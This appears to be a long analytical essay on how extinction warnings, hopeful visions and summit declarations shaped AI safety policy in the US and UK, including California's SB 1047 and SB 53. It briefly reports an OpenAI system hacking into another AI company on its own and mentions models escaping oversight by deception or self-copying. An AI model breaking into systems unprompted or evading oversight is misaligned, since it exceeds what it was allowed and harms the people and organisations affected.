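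- Ted Lieu, a Democrat, promoted a bipartisan bill requiring developers to build a kill switch into AI systems.
- Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar said they would propose a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence.
- Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, wanted a special session of Congress.
- Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, proposed a bipartisan select committee on AI.
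- Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, called for prudence and said "we need AI to flourish".

Coxon's warning didn't mention a specific bill, so each member attached it to a remedy they already liked or could propose quickly. That is a weakness by the standards of the fear appeal research, though the warning was a single resignation post rather than a legislative campaign like ControlAI's, which had worked towards one request for more than a year.

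Republican leaders, who controlled the timetable in both chambers, gave no sign of treating AI as urgent. The House had only four more days in session before the November election, and its Speaker, Mike Johnson, planned to use some of that time for a narrow bill on data centres. Johnson told CNN he preferred a "partnership" with AI companies (Gold and Wu, 2026, *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*). Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups feared that the Senate's negotiations, which OpenAI supported, would let the industry police itself.

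On 12 September Anthropic's Dario Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk all called for more government oversight of AI. Two days later Donald Trump dismissed efforts to limit the technology as a "conspiracy", according to Associated Press' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). But the Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, had telephoned the Democrat Amy Klobuchar on the evening of the 12th about legislation they were working on. He wanted guardrails that would address the most serious threats without harming the country's position in the AI race. Thune is the best example in the episode of a powerful Republican moving towards safety rules, and he still justified them with a race narrative.

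### Events that competed with the warnings

Members of Congress had other reasons to worry about AI in September. The table lists the main ones in order, but an event did not necessarily cause the response beside it.

| 2026 | What happened | What officeholders did |
|---|---|---|
| By May | Anthropic withheld Mythos, a model skilled at finding security flaws, from the public | The White House prepared to check the most powerful new models |
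| July | An OpenAI system hacked into another AI company on its own | Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an investigation in September |
| 8 September | Coxon published his warning | Dozens of members of Congress called for action |
| 12 September | Three company heads called for oversight | Thune spoke to Klobuchar; Trump rejected limits |

The White House changed its approach four months before Coxon resigned. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) attributes this to a new kind of model that could find software flaws quickly and precisely. Officials had heard extinction warnings for years without acting on them. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* describes how increasingly dangerous models led people in the administration to share worries that David Sacks had once ridiculed.

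The July incident had a similar effect in Congress. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that by early August, disclosures of break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had turned companies' essays about superintelligence into an urgent policy fight. Some lawmakers had also watched closed-door demonstrations of the newest systems, so they did not have to rely on other people's accounts of what the systems could do.

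The warnings probably affected how officials interpreted the incidents. A hacked company could have been an ordinary cyber security story, but after years of predictions that AI systems would escape human control, many officials saw it as an early example of this. The warnings also reached many more members in a week than any incident had. It seems fair to credit the incidents with making the danger believable and Coxon with getting members to pay attention to it for a few days.

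The White House responded to its new concern largely informally. By July the government had approved the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic before their wide release, although no law required it (Axios' *AI+ Government*, 2026). Trump met company heads in late September, and a group called the Super Intelligence Force began to develop a process for reporting incidents, which companies told reporters was not straightforward. On 25 September Axios still judged Trump little inclined to pursue safeguards, and contrasted him with Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman who wanted a binding treaty with China and international inspections.

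Voluntary cooperation is quick, and it may have kept some models off the market until someone had tested them. But it is a weak long-term commitment, because companies can withdraw from it and a new president can stop asking for it.

### Complaints about the messengers

By late October, even politicians who favoured AI had lost patience with its leading companies. In *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026), lawmakers said that chief executives alternated between promising prosperity and predicting doom, sometimes in the same appearance. Officials and lawmakers wished that AI founders would "shut up and just build their products ... safely". According to Curi, talk of catastrophe and conscious machines was turning a complicated debate about regulation into a moral panic.

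The named politicians were not all making the same complaint:

- Bernie Moreno, a Republican senator, wrote to Amodei about "panic-inducing commentary". This is an objection to the warnings.
- John Curtis, also a Republican senator, said the industry was "tripping over their own shoelaces" in selling AI's value to the public. He wanted a better positive vision.
- Khanna objected that executives expected the world to accept some harm in return for the benefits, and said billionaires could not be trusted with safety. He thought they worried too little.
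- Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator, wanted to campaign against the industry's political money and its closeness to Trump.

Only Moreno's complaint clearly counts against extinction warnings. Some of the other complaints would apply to a company head who never mentioned extinction. Curi also cites a poll in which most Americans thought AI was bad for society. That is a serious problem for companies that want to build data centres but less of one for people who want rules, since voters who dislike a product are more likely to accept limits on it.

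When a company head warns that the product could end the world but keeps making it, listeners can conclude either that the executive doesn't really believe the warning or that the executive is reckless. ControlAI's statement also mixes danger with benefits, but it attributes them to different kinds of AI and asks for a single rule. That may be why the mixture did not put off British signatories, although nobody has tested this explanation.

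Some critics suspected that the warnings served the AI companies' business interests. Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, suggested that the real reason for a slowdown might be the huge sums Anthropic and OpenAI were spending. They pointed out that Amodei wanted the largest companies to be able to coordinate, which they called "cartelization". Altman had just postponed OpenAI's public share offering, citing safety. The delay could have been a costly precaution, or safety could have been an excuse for a company whose finances worried investors.

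The suspicion doesn't fit Coxon very well, because he lost money by speaking. A speaker's motive also doesn't determine whether the warning is true. But legislators who can't judge the technical claim have to rely on the speaker, so motive matters a good deal to whether they act.

The White House's quarrel with Anthropic had more to do with the company's conduct. Officials learned on 8 October that Anthropic's models had caused safety incidents affecting government websites, and the company announced them publicly the next evening. Amodei had not mentioned them when he met Trump in late September. "They were hiding the ball," one official told Curi. Anthropic said it had informed the White House and the agencies once its reviews were complete. An executive who warns about catastrophe is judged more harshly for reporting a small accident late. Anthropic had also sent Congress inconsistent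 messages, publishing a draft bill and then withdrawing support for parts of it.

### Whether extinction warnings backfire

The politicians in both countries who did not act had different reasons, and a campaigner would need to answer each of them differently.

| Reaction | Example from 2026 | What might change it |
|---|---|---|
| Disbelief | A senior House Democrat said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong" | Tests, incidents and independent experts |
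| Distrust of the messenger | Moreno accused Amodei of spreading panic | A speaker with nothing to gain |
| Agreement without action | House Democrats postponed the subject to 2027 | A specific measure, votes and time |

The case that extinction warnings backfire runs from disbelief to distrust and then to lost support:

1. Most officeholders find it hard to believe that AI could kill everyone within a few years.
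2. When they hear a claim they find unbelievable, they trust the speaker less on other subjects.
3. Speakers who have lost that trust can't win support even for modest measures, such as testing models before release.
4. Extinction warnings therefore leave safety policy with less support than milder warnings would.

The first premise is true of some officeholders, such as the senior Democrat in the table, who led the party's members on a committee and spoke anonymously to Solender. But many British parliamentarians signed a statement about the risk, and officials in the Trump administration changed their minds as models improved. A warning that seems extreme may seem prescient two years later. Giving a date is risky, though, because if AI has caused no mass deaths by 2030, legislators will remember who said it might kill everyone by then.

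The main evidence that listeners who disbelieve a claim also come to distrust the speaker is the same Democrat's remark that extreme predictions usually undermine the credibility of the people who make them. This is one person's view, but it comes from the kind of senior legislator whom campaigners need to persuade. García Martínez argues instead that toning down a message to please a listener loses more trust, because politicians talk to each other and notice the difference. Both could be right, since a campaigner who believes the extreme claim may lose some listeners by making it and others by hiding it.

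The third premise is the weakest. The sceptical Democrat still wanted Congress to get "a better handle" on AI and supported a select committee, saying that it could "do that work for me". The British government rejected a kill switch but proposed inspection powers a few weeks later. In both cases, doubt about the most extreme claim accompanied support for modest measures. An extreme demand can also make a moderate one look reasonable, so a bill to ban superintelligence may help a senator who wants only testing. There is no evidence from either country that this happened.

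The conclusion depends on what would have happened under a milder message, which nobody knows. There is some evidence that the warnings discredited the people who gave them, especially chief executives, but no good evidence that the warnings reduced officeholders' support for safety rules.

Wimbish and Dayen argue that the damage comes from people believing the warnings rather than dismissing them. They think Coxon's warning set off a "mass panic", the worst setting for making good policy, and that existing laws could deal with AI companies. They worry that frightened legislators would give the largest firms permission to coordinate. The history of biodefence gives this some support, since Congress responded to the anthrax letters by passing laws almost unanimously, with too little thought about the risks of new laboratories. But it also shows that alarm can lead to legislation. In September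 2026 the panic produced proposals and statements, but the leaders of both chambers were never frightened enough to rush anything through.

### Agreement without action

Most of the American politicians who spoke up after Coxon's post agreed that AI was an enormous problem and did not distrust him, but they did not expect to act soon. Joe Morelle, a House Democrat, said AI should be a top priority in the next Congress. Greg Landsman, another House Democrat, thought regulating it was straightforward compared with fixing the national debt, and blamed Johnson for not caring. Their party had no majority, so they could promise action in 2027 with little political risk. Even the popular idea of a select committee met resistance from members who feared it would take work away from their own committees.

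Some Republicans doubted that Congress could manage it. Senator Rick Scott listed the budget and election security among its failures, then asked, "So you think we're going to get AI done?" In Witte's terms, Scott did not seriously doubt the threat but had very little sense of efficacy, and frightening him further would not have made the Senate more able to act.

Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, told the Associated Press, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment." Congress acted quickly in the 2008 financial crisis and at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. Both times, voters were already losing jobs or dying, so legislators would have been blamed for doing nothing. They can postpone responding to a forecast, even a terrifying one from someone who builds the technology, without visible consequences.

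Milder arguments have also led to little action. In 2024, a bipartisan Senate group recommended spending at least $32 billion on developing AI and making it safe, but little followed. A bipartisan bill to protect children on the internet has stalled repeatedly, although messages about children performed most consistently in Trippenbach and colleagues' tests on the public.

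## Positive visions of AI and what leaders did with them

Extinction warnings got British and American legislators talking about AI, but neither country has yet passed a law in response. Some advocates conclude that leaders also need a positive vision of AI. Governments have been testing that idea since 2023 at four international AI summits, whose hosts gave increasing attention to AI's benefits. The evidence on those governments, and on the companies that made promises to them, comes mostly from published texts, which show what officials agreed to but not what they privately thought.

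### Abundance, trust and human control

The most ambitious positive vision of AI is that fast progress will bring abundance. In October 2024 Anthropic's Dario Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, imagined a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning millions of copies of an AI system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He thought biology's most important discoveries could come at least ten times as often. In his "dream scenario", poor countries' economies would grow by 20% a year, which would make them about six times as large after a decade.

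Amodei also explained why he usually talked about danger. He thought market forces would bring many of the benefits anyway, whereas people's choices could greatly change the risks. But he wanted to give people something to rally around, and wrote that "we need hope as well". His point about market forces is a problem for anyone who uses a vision of abundance to argue for safety rules, because a leader who expects the benefits to arrive anyway may see no need to pass a law to get them.

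The essay does contain a plan, which Amodei calls an "entente strategy". A coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, build larger AI systems quickly and keep key equipment from its adversaries. It would use military superiority as a stick and, as a carrot, offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported it. Amodei compares this offer to Atoms for Peace. The best-known hopeful essay about AI therefore includes a race narrative. The physicist Max Tegmark, who wants nobody to build superintelligence, describes a camp within AI safety whose members think it is inevitable and want their own side to build it first.

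Other people promise benefits on condition that AI is safe. Michelle Donelan told delegates in 2023 that dealing with the risks was "the only way to safely unlock extraordinary opportunities" (*Secretary of State Michelle Donelan opens the AI Safety Summit*). Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, made the same point at the White House in September 2026: "Safety is how trust is earned" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). California's government also made this argument for SB 53. The argument is weaker if people use AI whether or not they trust it, and hundreds of millions took up chatbots before most countries had rules for them.

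Another promise is that humans will stay in charge. In November 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, proposed a "humanist superintelligence", meaning very advanced systems that "always work for, in service of, people and humanity more generally". Tegmark and ControlAI would keep specialised AI for medicine and science but not build superintelligence. A leader can promise human control without choosing between these positions, although Suleyman wants to build a form of superintelligence and ControlAI wants to ban it.

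### Why hope might outlast alarm

People who favour positive visions argue that leaders can campaign on a good future, which gives them a reason to keep working towards it. They say allies will join, and stay, if they get a share of the benefits. Because the commitment doesn't depend on people staying frightened, it can survive years when nothing alarming happens. They therefore expect a law or treaty based on hope to last longer than one passed in a panic.

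Leaders campaign on AI's benefits, but they rarely present safety as the way to get them. On 29 September 2026 Donald Trump launched an AI-powered website for federal services and promised not to "stifle" a technology that he expects to eclipse the Industrial Revolution. Andy Burnham did not mention AI in a major speech shortly before he became Britain's prime minister, as Richard Whittle noted in the University of Salford's *Expert comment* (2026). Ritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, thinks an AI bill could attract both Reform UK and Green voters and cites polls showing up to 89% support for regulation. He also writes that "we need hope", but most of his reasons for wanting the bill are harms, from mass delusion to pandemics worse than Covid-19. AI rules may win votes, but probably from people who are worried about AI.

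Sharing benefits can hold an agreement together, as it did for the International Atomic Energy Agency. What members give in return matters just as much. In Amodei's plan, members would support the coalition's efforts to promote democracy, which could win allies without making any AI system safer.

The effect of a positive vision also depends on who is in power. Supporters made a hopeful case for the clean energy credits in the Inflation Reduction Act, but a new Congress cut many of the credits within three years. The AI summits offer a closer test, because many of the same governments met repeatedly while the theme moved from safety towards opportunity.

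### Four summits

| Summit | Official text | Governments behind it | What companies or funders offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | Government testing of models before release |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Seoul Declaration and a ministerial statement | 10 countries and the EU for the first, 27 and the EU for the second | Published limits on dangerous models |
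| Paris, February 2025 | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable AI | About 60, including China and India but not the US or UK | Investment and a fund for public-interest AI |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | AI Impact Summit Declaration | 88 countries and international organisations, including the US, UK and China | Data on how people use AI, and tests in more languages |

#### Bletchley Park

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) opens with AI's "enormous global opportunities" in areas such as health, education and clean energy, then warns that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The summit would have had little purpose without that warning, so the declaration was mainly a threat narrative with a hopeful opening. The signatories agreed to study the risks together, develop their own policies and meet again.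 They set no limits on what companies could build, and they called a "pro-innovation" approach to regulation important.

Side agreements produced more concrete results. Quartz's *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance* reports that Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, celebrated a deal to vet companies' models before release and a plan for an expert panel like the UN's on climate change. A government statement to the UK Parliament also listed a scientific report led by computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the launch of an AI Safety Institute to test models.

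The report has appeared regularly since, and the institute still exists. The testing deal started poorly. In late April 2024, Politico found that three of the four developers had not yet provided the access they promised, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. By the end of that year, British and American officials had tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release.

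#### Seoul

In the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), leaders called safety, innovation and inclusivity "interrelated goals". The next day's ministerial statement was more specific about danger. Ministers recognised that a model might help someone make chemical or biological weapons, or might escape human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself. They planned to work with companies and scientists to determine when such risks would become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready for the next summit, in France. China did not join either text.

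Sixteen companies, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and China's Zhipu AI, signed the separate Frontier AI Safety Commitments (Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*). Each promised to define the risks it considered "intolerable" and not to develop or deploy a model that crossed that line (*Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, a summary by the law firm Freshfields). The details were due before the French summit.

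The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, found in February 2025 that most, including Mistral AI, Meta and xAI, had not kept every part of the promise (Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025)). Four more companies signed after the summit, bringing the total to twenty. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, counted twelve with published policies. In *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, it lists six that had published nothing, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, and two, IBM and Samsung, that had published something narrower.

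Twelve of the twenty companies published a safety policy, which is a fairly good result for a promise with no penalty, although publishing a policy doesn't prove that a company follows it. The request was specific and had a deadline, so outsiders could see which companies had ignored it. California later made published safety frameworks a legal duty for the largest developers. Governments did worse on their own part, because the Paris statement contained no risk thresholds.

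#### Paris

France called its meeting the AI Action Summit. Most of the official statement dealt with access to AI, jobs, competition and energy use. Governments said that AI should be safe and trustworthy but added no new safety obligations. President Emmanuel Macron used the occasion to announce €109 billion of investment in French AI. Amodei, despite his own hopeful essay, called the summit a "missed opportunity", saying governments had given too little attention to the technology's pace and risks.

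J. D. Vance, the American vice president, offered a positive vision that set safety aside. "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety," he told the other leaders, saying he had come to talk about opportunity. He argued that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" and that heavy regulation could kill a new industry. He promised benefits for workers, warned against partnerships with authoritarian governments, and suggested that large companies asked for safety rules to protect themselves from competitors. He acknowledged that some safety concerns would remain.

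The United States and Britain then refused to sign the statement. The British government said it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. Critics suspected that British ministers wanted to stay close to Washington. Both explanations could be true, but the text the two countries turned down was largely hopeful, not an extinction warning.

Three days after the summit, Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It would concentrate on threats such as the use of AI to carry out cyberattacks or make weapons, and no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech. The new name suited a government that wanted to talk about growth and security, but the institute continued its testing. It has now outlasted two changes of prime minister. The American equivalent also survived under new names,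 but its budget of about $10 million a year is roughly an eighth of the British one, according to ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

#### New Delhi

India called its meeting the AI Impact Summit and gave it a Sanskrit motto about welfare and happiness for all. The summit's declaration dealt mainly with voluntary measures to spread AI's benefits through cheaper access, skills and scientific cooperation. The United States signed this time, although Michael Kratsios, who led its delegation, said in New Delhi that his government "totally" rejected global governance of AI.

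The companies' promises were easy to accept. They agreed to publish anonymised information about how people use AI and to improve tests in languages other than English. Anthropic and OpenAI were already publishing usage studies. No company promised to hold back a dangerous model, so the commitments were much weaker than those made in Seoul.

### Why the wording changed

The sequence of summits suggests that more governments take part when the vision of AI is positive, but that they are asked to do less. Several other things changed over the same period, though.

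Donald Trump's return to office is the obvious explanation for America's refusal to sign in Paris, since the Biden administration had signed the texts at Bletchley and Seoul. But the theme had already begun to change in May 2024, six months before his election, when the leaders in Seoul were calling the next meeting the AI Action Summit. France wanted investors and had its own AI company, Mistral, to promote. India spoke for countries that were more worried about missing out on AI than about losing control of it.

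The number of signatures also depends on the guest list. Britain invited a small group to Bletchley, while India invited much of the world, so the longer list of signatories in New Delhi isn't evidence that its message persuaded more people. By then, models had also been in use for more than two years without a catastrophe, which would have made leaders less alarmed whoever hosted the summit.

The hopeful summits added no strong safety commitments, but the case that hope caused this is weak. Governments didn't bind themselves at Bletchley either, where worry about AI was greatest. The claim that alarm produces only short-lived commitments also looks doubtful. The British institute, probably the most useful result of the four meetings, began at Bletchley and lasted because successive governments found uses for it, including protecting national security and supporting a growing industry.

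### When benefits become a reason to hurry

If AI will cure diseases, more people will die with each year of delay, so praise of its benefits can easily become an argument for speed. In *Peter Kyle's Mansion House speech 2025*, Kyle described how Soviet officials ordered engineers to copy an American microchip exactly and lost the chip race. He concluded that Britain must "think like the US, not act like the USSR". The Trump administration's AI Action Plan also links prosperity to speed.

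The argument for speed leaves out the chance of losing the benefits altogether. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI would bring equal benefits in each of the next fifty years unless a disaster ended them. A one-year delay would give up 2% of the total. The delay would be worth it if it lowered the chance of disaster by a little over two percentage points, even before counting the harm the disaster would do. Someone who thinks delay reduces the risk by less than that should prefer to go faster.

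Amodei's own view has changed in this way. In January 2026 he published a companion essay about the dangers, *The Adolescence of Technology*, in which he doubted whether society was mature enough for the power it was about to receive. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, still hoped to cure most major diseases within a decade, and recalled that his father had died of an illness that became curable a few years later. But he now wanted companies to slow down, because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors and because the July break-in by OpenAI's agents had alarmed him. He thought a 2023 proposal for a pause had made little sense because researchers could not have learned much about controlling dangerous models from the weak ones available then.

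He proposed three steps:

- Outside evaluators would work inside each leading company with access like an employee's.
- Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help.
- Democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones and check that they complied.

Anthropic committed to the evaluators immediately. Two months later, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) set out principles for a law, including a speed limit on AI that improves itself. He still opposed a pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", so his argument for caution still included the race narrative from his hopeful essay.

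As a first step, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. Amodei said the delay could grow (The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026)). *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) called the offer hopelessly inadequate. Häggström assumed that six more generations of models might separate the start of rapid self-improvement from extremely capable AI, in which case the waits would total 12 weeks. A short wait could still set a precedent for a longer one if the company observes it, but only a law would bind its competitors.

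### A "morally binding" accord

Trump responded to the summer's safety failures with the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement that he compared to a constitution. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September 2026, accepting "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by their boards. Basu summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

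Alarming incidents put the accord on the agenda, and optimism shaped its terms. Trump called it "morally binding", which means no court can enforce it, although the text leaves room for later laws. David Sacks presented it as proof that companies were taking responsibility. Amodei called it "a start". If the evaluators get real access, the accord could do more than the declarations from Paris and New Delhi. But a company that ignored it would risk only embarrassment and the president's anger.

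### Burnham and the Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 Burnham told a committee of MPs that AI was approaching a point where it might improve itself without human direction. He relied on a letter from the AI Security Institute, whose staff believed, with great uncertainty, that AI's abilities could exceed people's ability to control them. They also found "no reliable evidence" that current safety methods would be adequate for much more capable systems. Burnham added that AI tools had helped attackers disrupt the Department for Work and Pensions the week before.

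He tried not to sound only frightening. He said that it was not "all doom" and that he did not want to be alarmist, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). His official statement, from the Prime Minister's Office, begins with better healthcare, good jobs and growth before it turns to the "dangerous tipping point". It proposes a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails:

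- People can make AI do what they want, notice when it goes wrong and intervene.
- Developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Inspectors could check whether a company reports incidents or admits outside experts. They would find it much harder to check whether people can control a system more capable than themselves, and public confidence is an aim rather than a rule. The compact also leaves open whether anyone may build superintelligence, so Suleyman and ControlAI could both endorse its central principle.

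Burnham's plan offers other countries an incentive more relevant to safety than the one Amodei proposed. He invited them to use the AI Security Institute's expertise, so governments without their own laboratories could test models. He will also chair a new Cabinet committee to manage AI safely and gain its benefits. An earlier announcement in September had presented Britain as an honest broker between larger powers (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*).

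Burnham's warning came with a remedy and a promised benefit, which is closer to what the fear appeal research recommends than Jacob Coxon's resignation post was. But it came just after a serious cyberattack, so any support it gains won't show whether combining these messages worked. Leaders would sign the compact at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027, although Burnham admits that the world can't wait that long to act. In *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, Barker (2026) expects that the timetable could shift dramatically.

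The AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed international standards before the G20 leaders meet in Miami this December. The G20 works by consensus, so Burnham will eventually need the agreement of Trump, who is hosting the meeting. Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

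## The arguments behind AI safety laws that passed and failed

Trump's accord is only "morally binding", and no government has yet signed Burnham's compact. A law is a harder test of a message than either, because it has to specify who must do what. Few places have tried to write one for the most advanced AI models. The evidence comes mainly from bills, committee reports and governors' messages, so it records the reasons officeholders were willing to give in public.

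### One senator, one governor and two bills

California provides the closest comparison. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, wrote SB 1047 in 2024 and SB 53 in 2025, both about disasters that the largest AI models might cause. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024 and signed SB 53 exactly a year later.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. By contrast, SB 53 mostly requires large developers to publish their own plans for managing catastrophic risk, follow those plans and report serious incidents.

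| | SB 1047, as passed in 2024 | SB 53, in force since January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, at a cost above $100 million | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only to companies with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk is unreasonable | The company publishes how it assesses and reduces the risk |
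| Shutdown | Companies must be able to shut a model down promptly | No such duty |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| New regulator | A Board of Frontier Models | None |
| Largest penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, or 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation |

If the computing for a model had cost $1 billion, the largest fine for a first violation would have been $100 million under SB 1047, compared with $1 million under SB 53.

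Legislators made SB 53 less strict to satisfy opponents, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). They dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, cut the largest penalty from $10 million and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million.

### Warnings in both hearings

The documents only partly support the conclusion that SB 1047 failed because its supporters talked about doom and that SB 53 passed because they talked about trust.

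California's SB 1047 and SB 53 begin with the same hopeful points, that the state leads the world in AI and that the technology could improve medicine and wildfire forecasting. SB 1047 then turns directly to weapons of mass destruction. In SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, catastrophic risk is the tenth of sixteen findings, after several about transparency and public trust. But SB 53 also names loss of control as a danger, while the findings in SB 1047 concentrate on weapons.

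The arguments at the hearings changed less than the bills did. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), Wiener began with AI's benefits, while the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, quoted the 2023 extinction statement. Seventeen months later, the Assembly committee's staff quoted the same statement in their analysis of SB 53. They also described students who used chatbots to identify four potential pandemic pathogens within an hour, and an AI system that designed 40,000 possible chemical weapons in six hours. Legislators who voted for SB 53 therefore saw a case at least as frightening as the one for SB 1047. Wiener's own pitch was more hopeful this time. He said the bill would demonstrate that "safety does not stifle success".

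Opponents also used warnings. In 2024 a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce said SB 1047 would miss the "very real risks" from small but malicious models and add to a patchwork of inconsistent rules. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, argued that the bill would freeze innovation and entrench the largest companies. A year later the Chamber of Commerce and its allies repeated the point about small models but softened their position to "oppose unless amended".

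Anthropic made the largest change in support when it endorsed SB 53. The company wrote that the bill would formalise practices it and its main competitors already followed, and stop them from abandoning those practices to compete. It contrasted the bill with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before. A developer had good reason to prefer a law that required little new from it and also bound its rivals.

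### What changed Newsom's mind

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, agreed with Senator Scott Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" but objected to the remedy. He wrote that a law covering only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller ones might prove just as dangerous, and that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. Wiener's office published a reply from Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, who called the veto an "unnecessary and dangerous gamble", repeating a warning about danger that Newsom had already accepted.

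Newsom's main objection to SB 1047 applies at least as well to SB 53, which he signed. SB 53 uses the same computing threshold, its revenue threshold excludes more small companies, and its rules don't depend on where people use a model either. It partly answers the objection by requiring a state department to recommend better definitions each year, but the objection can't be the whole reason for the veto.

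Several other things had changed by the time Newsom signed:

- SB 53 cost companies much less. KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* recalls that SB 1047 had "spooked" Nancy Pelosi and other prominent politicians who were nervous about upsetting the industry.
- Newsom had an expert report to rely on. After the veto he asked Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, and two other academics to lead a working group. In June 2025 it recommended transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. The three leaders then praised SB 53 in the press release from the California Governor's Office.
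- Washington was no longer a reason to wait. In 2024 Newsom had pointed to the guidance that a federal AI safety institute was preparing. Newsom (2025), in *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message*, pointed instead to the absence of national standards, and offered California's law as a "blueprint".

The expert report probably helped because it gave Newsom a remedy he could present as evidence-based. The bill didn't follow the report completely, since the working group had supported independent evaluation and warned against thresholds based on company size. The Legislature passed both bills by wide margins, so the comparison is about what persuaded one governor.

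### New York and Illinois

The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, found that after the controversy over SB 1047, state bills moved away from liability and towards transparency. New York's RAISE Act is an example. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes before signing it that December, including a cut in the maximum fine for a first violation to $1 million. She presented the result as building on California's law to create a common standard, though New York gives companies 72 hours to report a serious incident and California gives them 15 days. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state has already opened registration for large developers.

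Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Less than a year earlier, California had removed a similar requirement to reduce opposition. By the time Illinois acted, Anthropic had withheld Mythos from the public, which may have given legislators more reason to check companies' claims. They could also build on California's law.

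### How AI rules become partisan

Agreement on AI had already weakened quickly in Illinois, where Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff found the reverse of the pattern they described in Idaho. Supporters in Idaho had dropped an argument about racial bias in favour of one about transparency. In Illinois, both parties supported a 2019 law requiring employers to notify job applicants and get their consent before using AI to analyse video interviews. A 2021 amendment required employers that relied solely on AI to choose whom to interview in person to report applicants' race and ethnicity. A small group of Republicans voted against it, although it had no enforcement provisions.

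Jacobson and colleagues identify four things that can make a new issue partisan: how supporters define the problem, what kind of rule they propose, who speaks for it, and which existing policy dispute it becomes part of. Colorado is a good test case because its legislature considered two AI bills a year apart.

| | Insurance pricing, 2021 | Facial recognition, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Main problem described | Racial discrimination | Several, including privacy and discrimination |
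| Main witnesses | Twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups against ten insurance associations | Six academics, all in favour |
| Existing dispute | Regulation of private business | Policing, but also schools |
| Rule | Companies test their own systems and report | A pause on new purchases by police and public schools |
| Vote | Along party lines | Some Republicans in favour |

The facial recognition bill was stricter than the insurance bill but won more Republican votes, including from some of the insurance bill's vocal opponents. Its cost fell on public agencies rather than established companies, which probably helped as much as the choice of witnesses did. In Idaho, companies that sell bail bonds helped write the 2019 bill because the software it regulated threatened their business.

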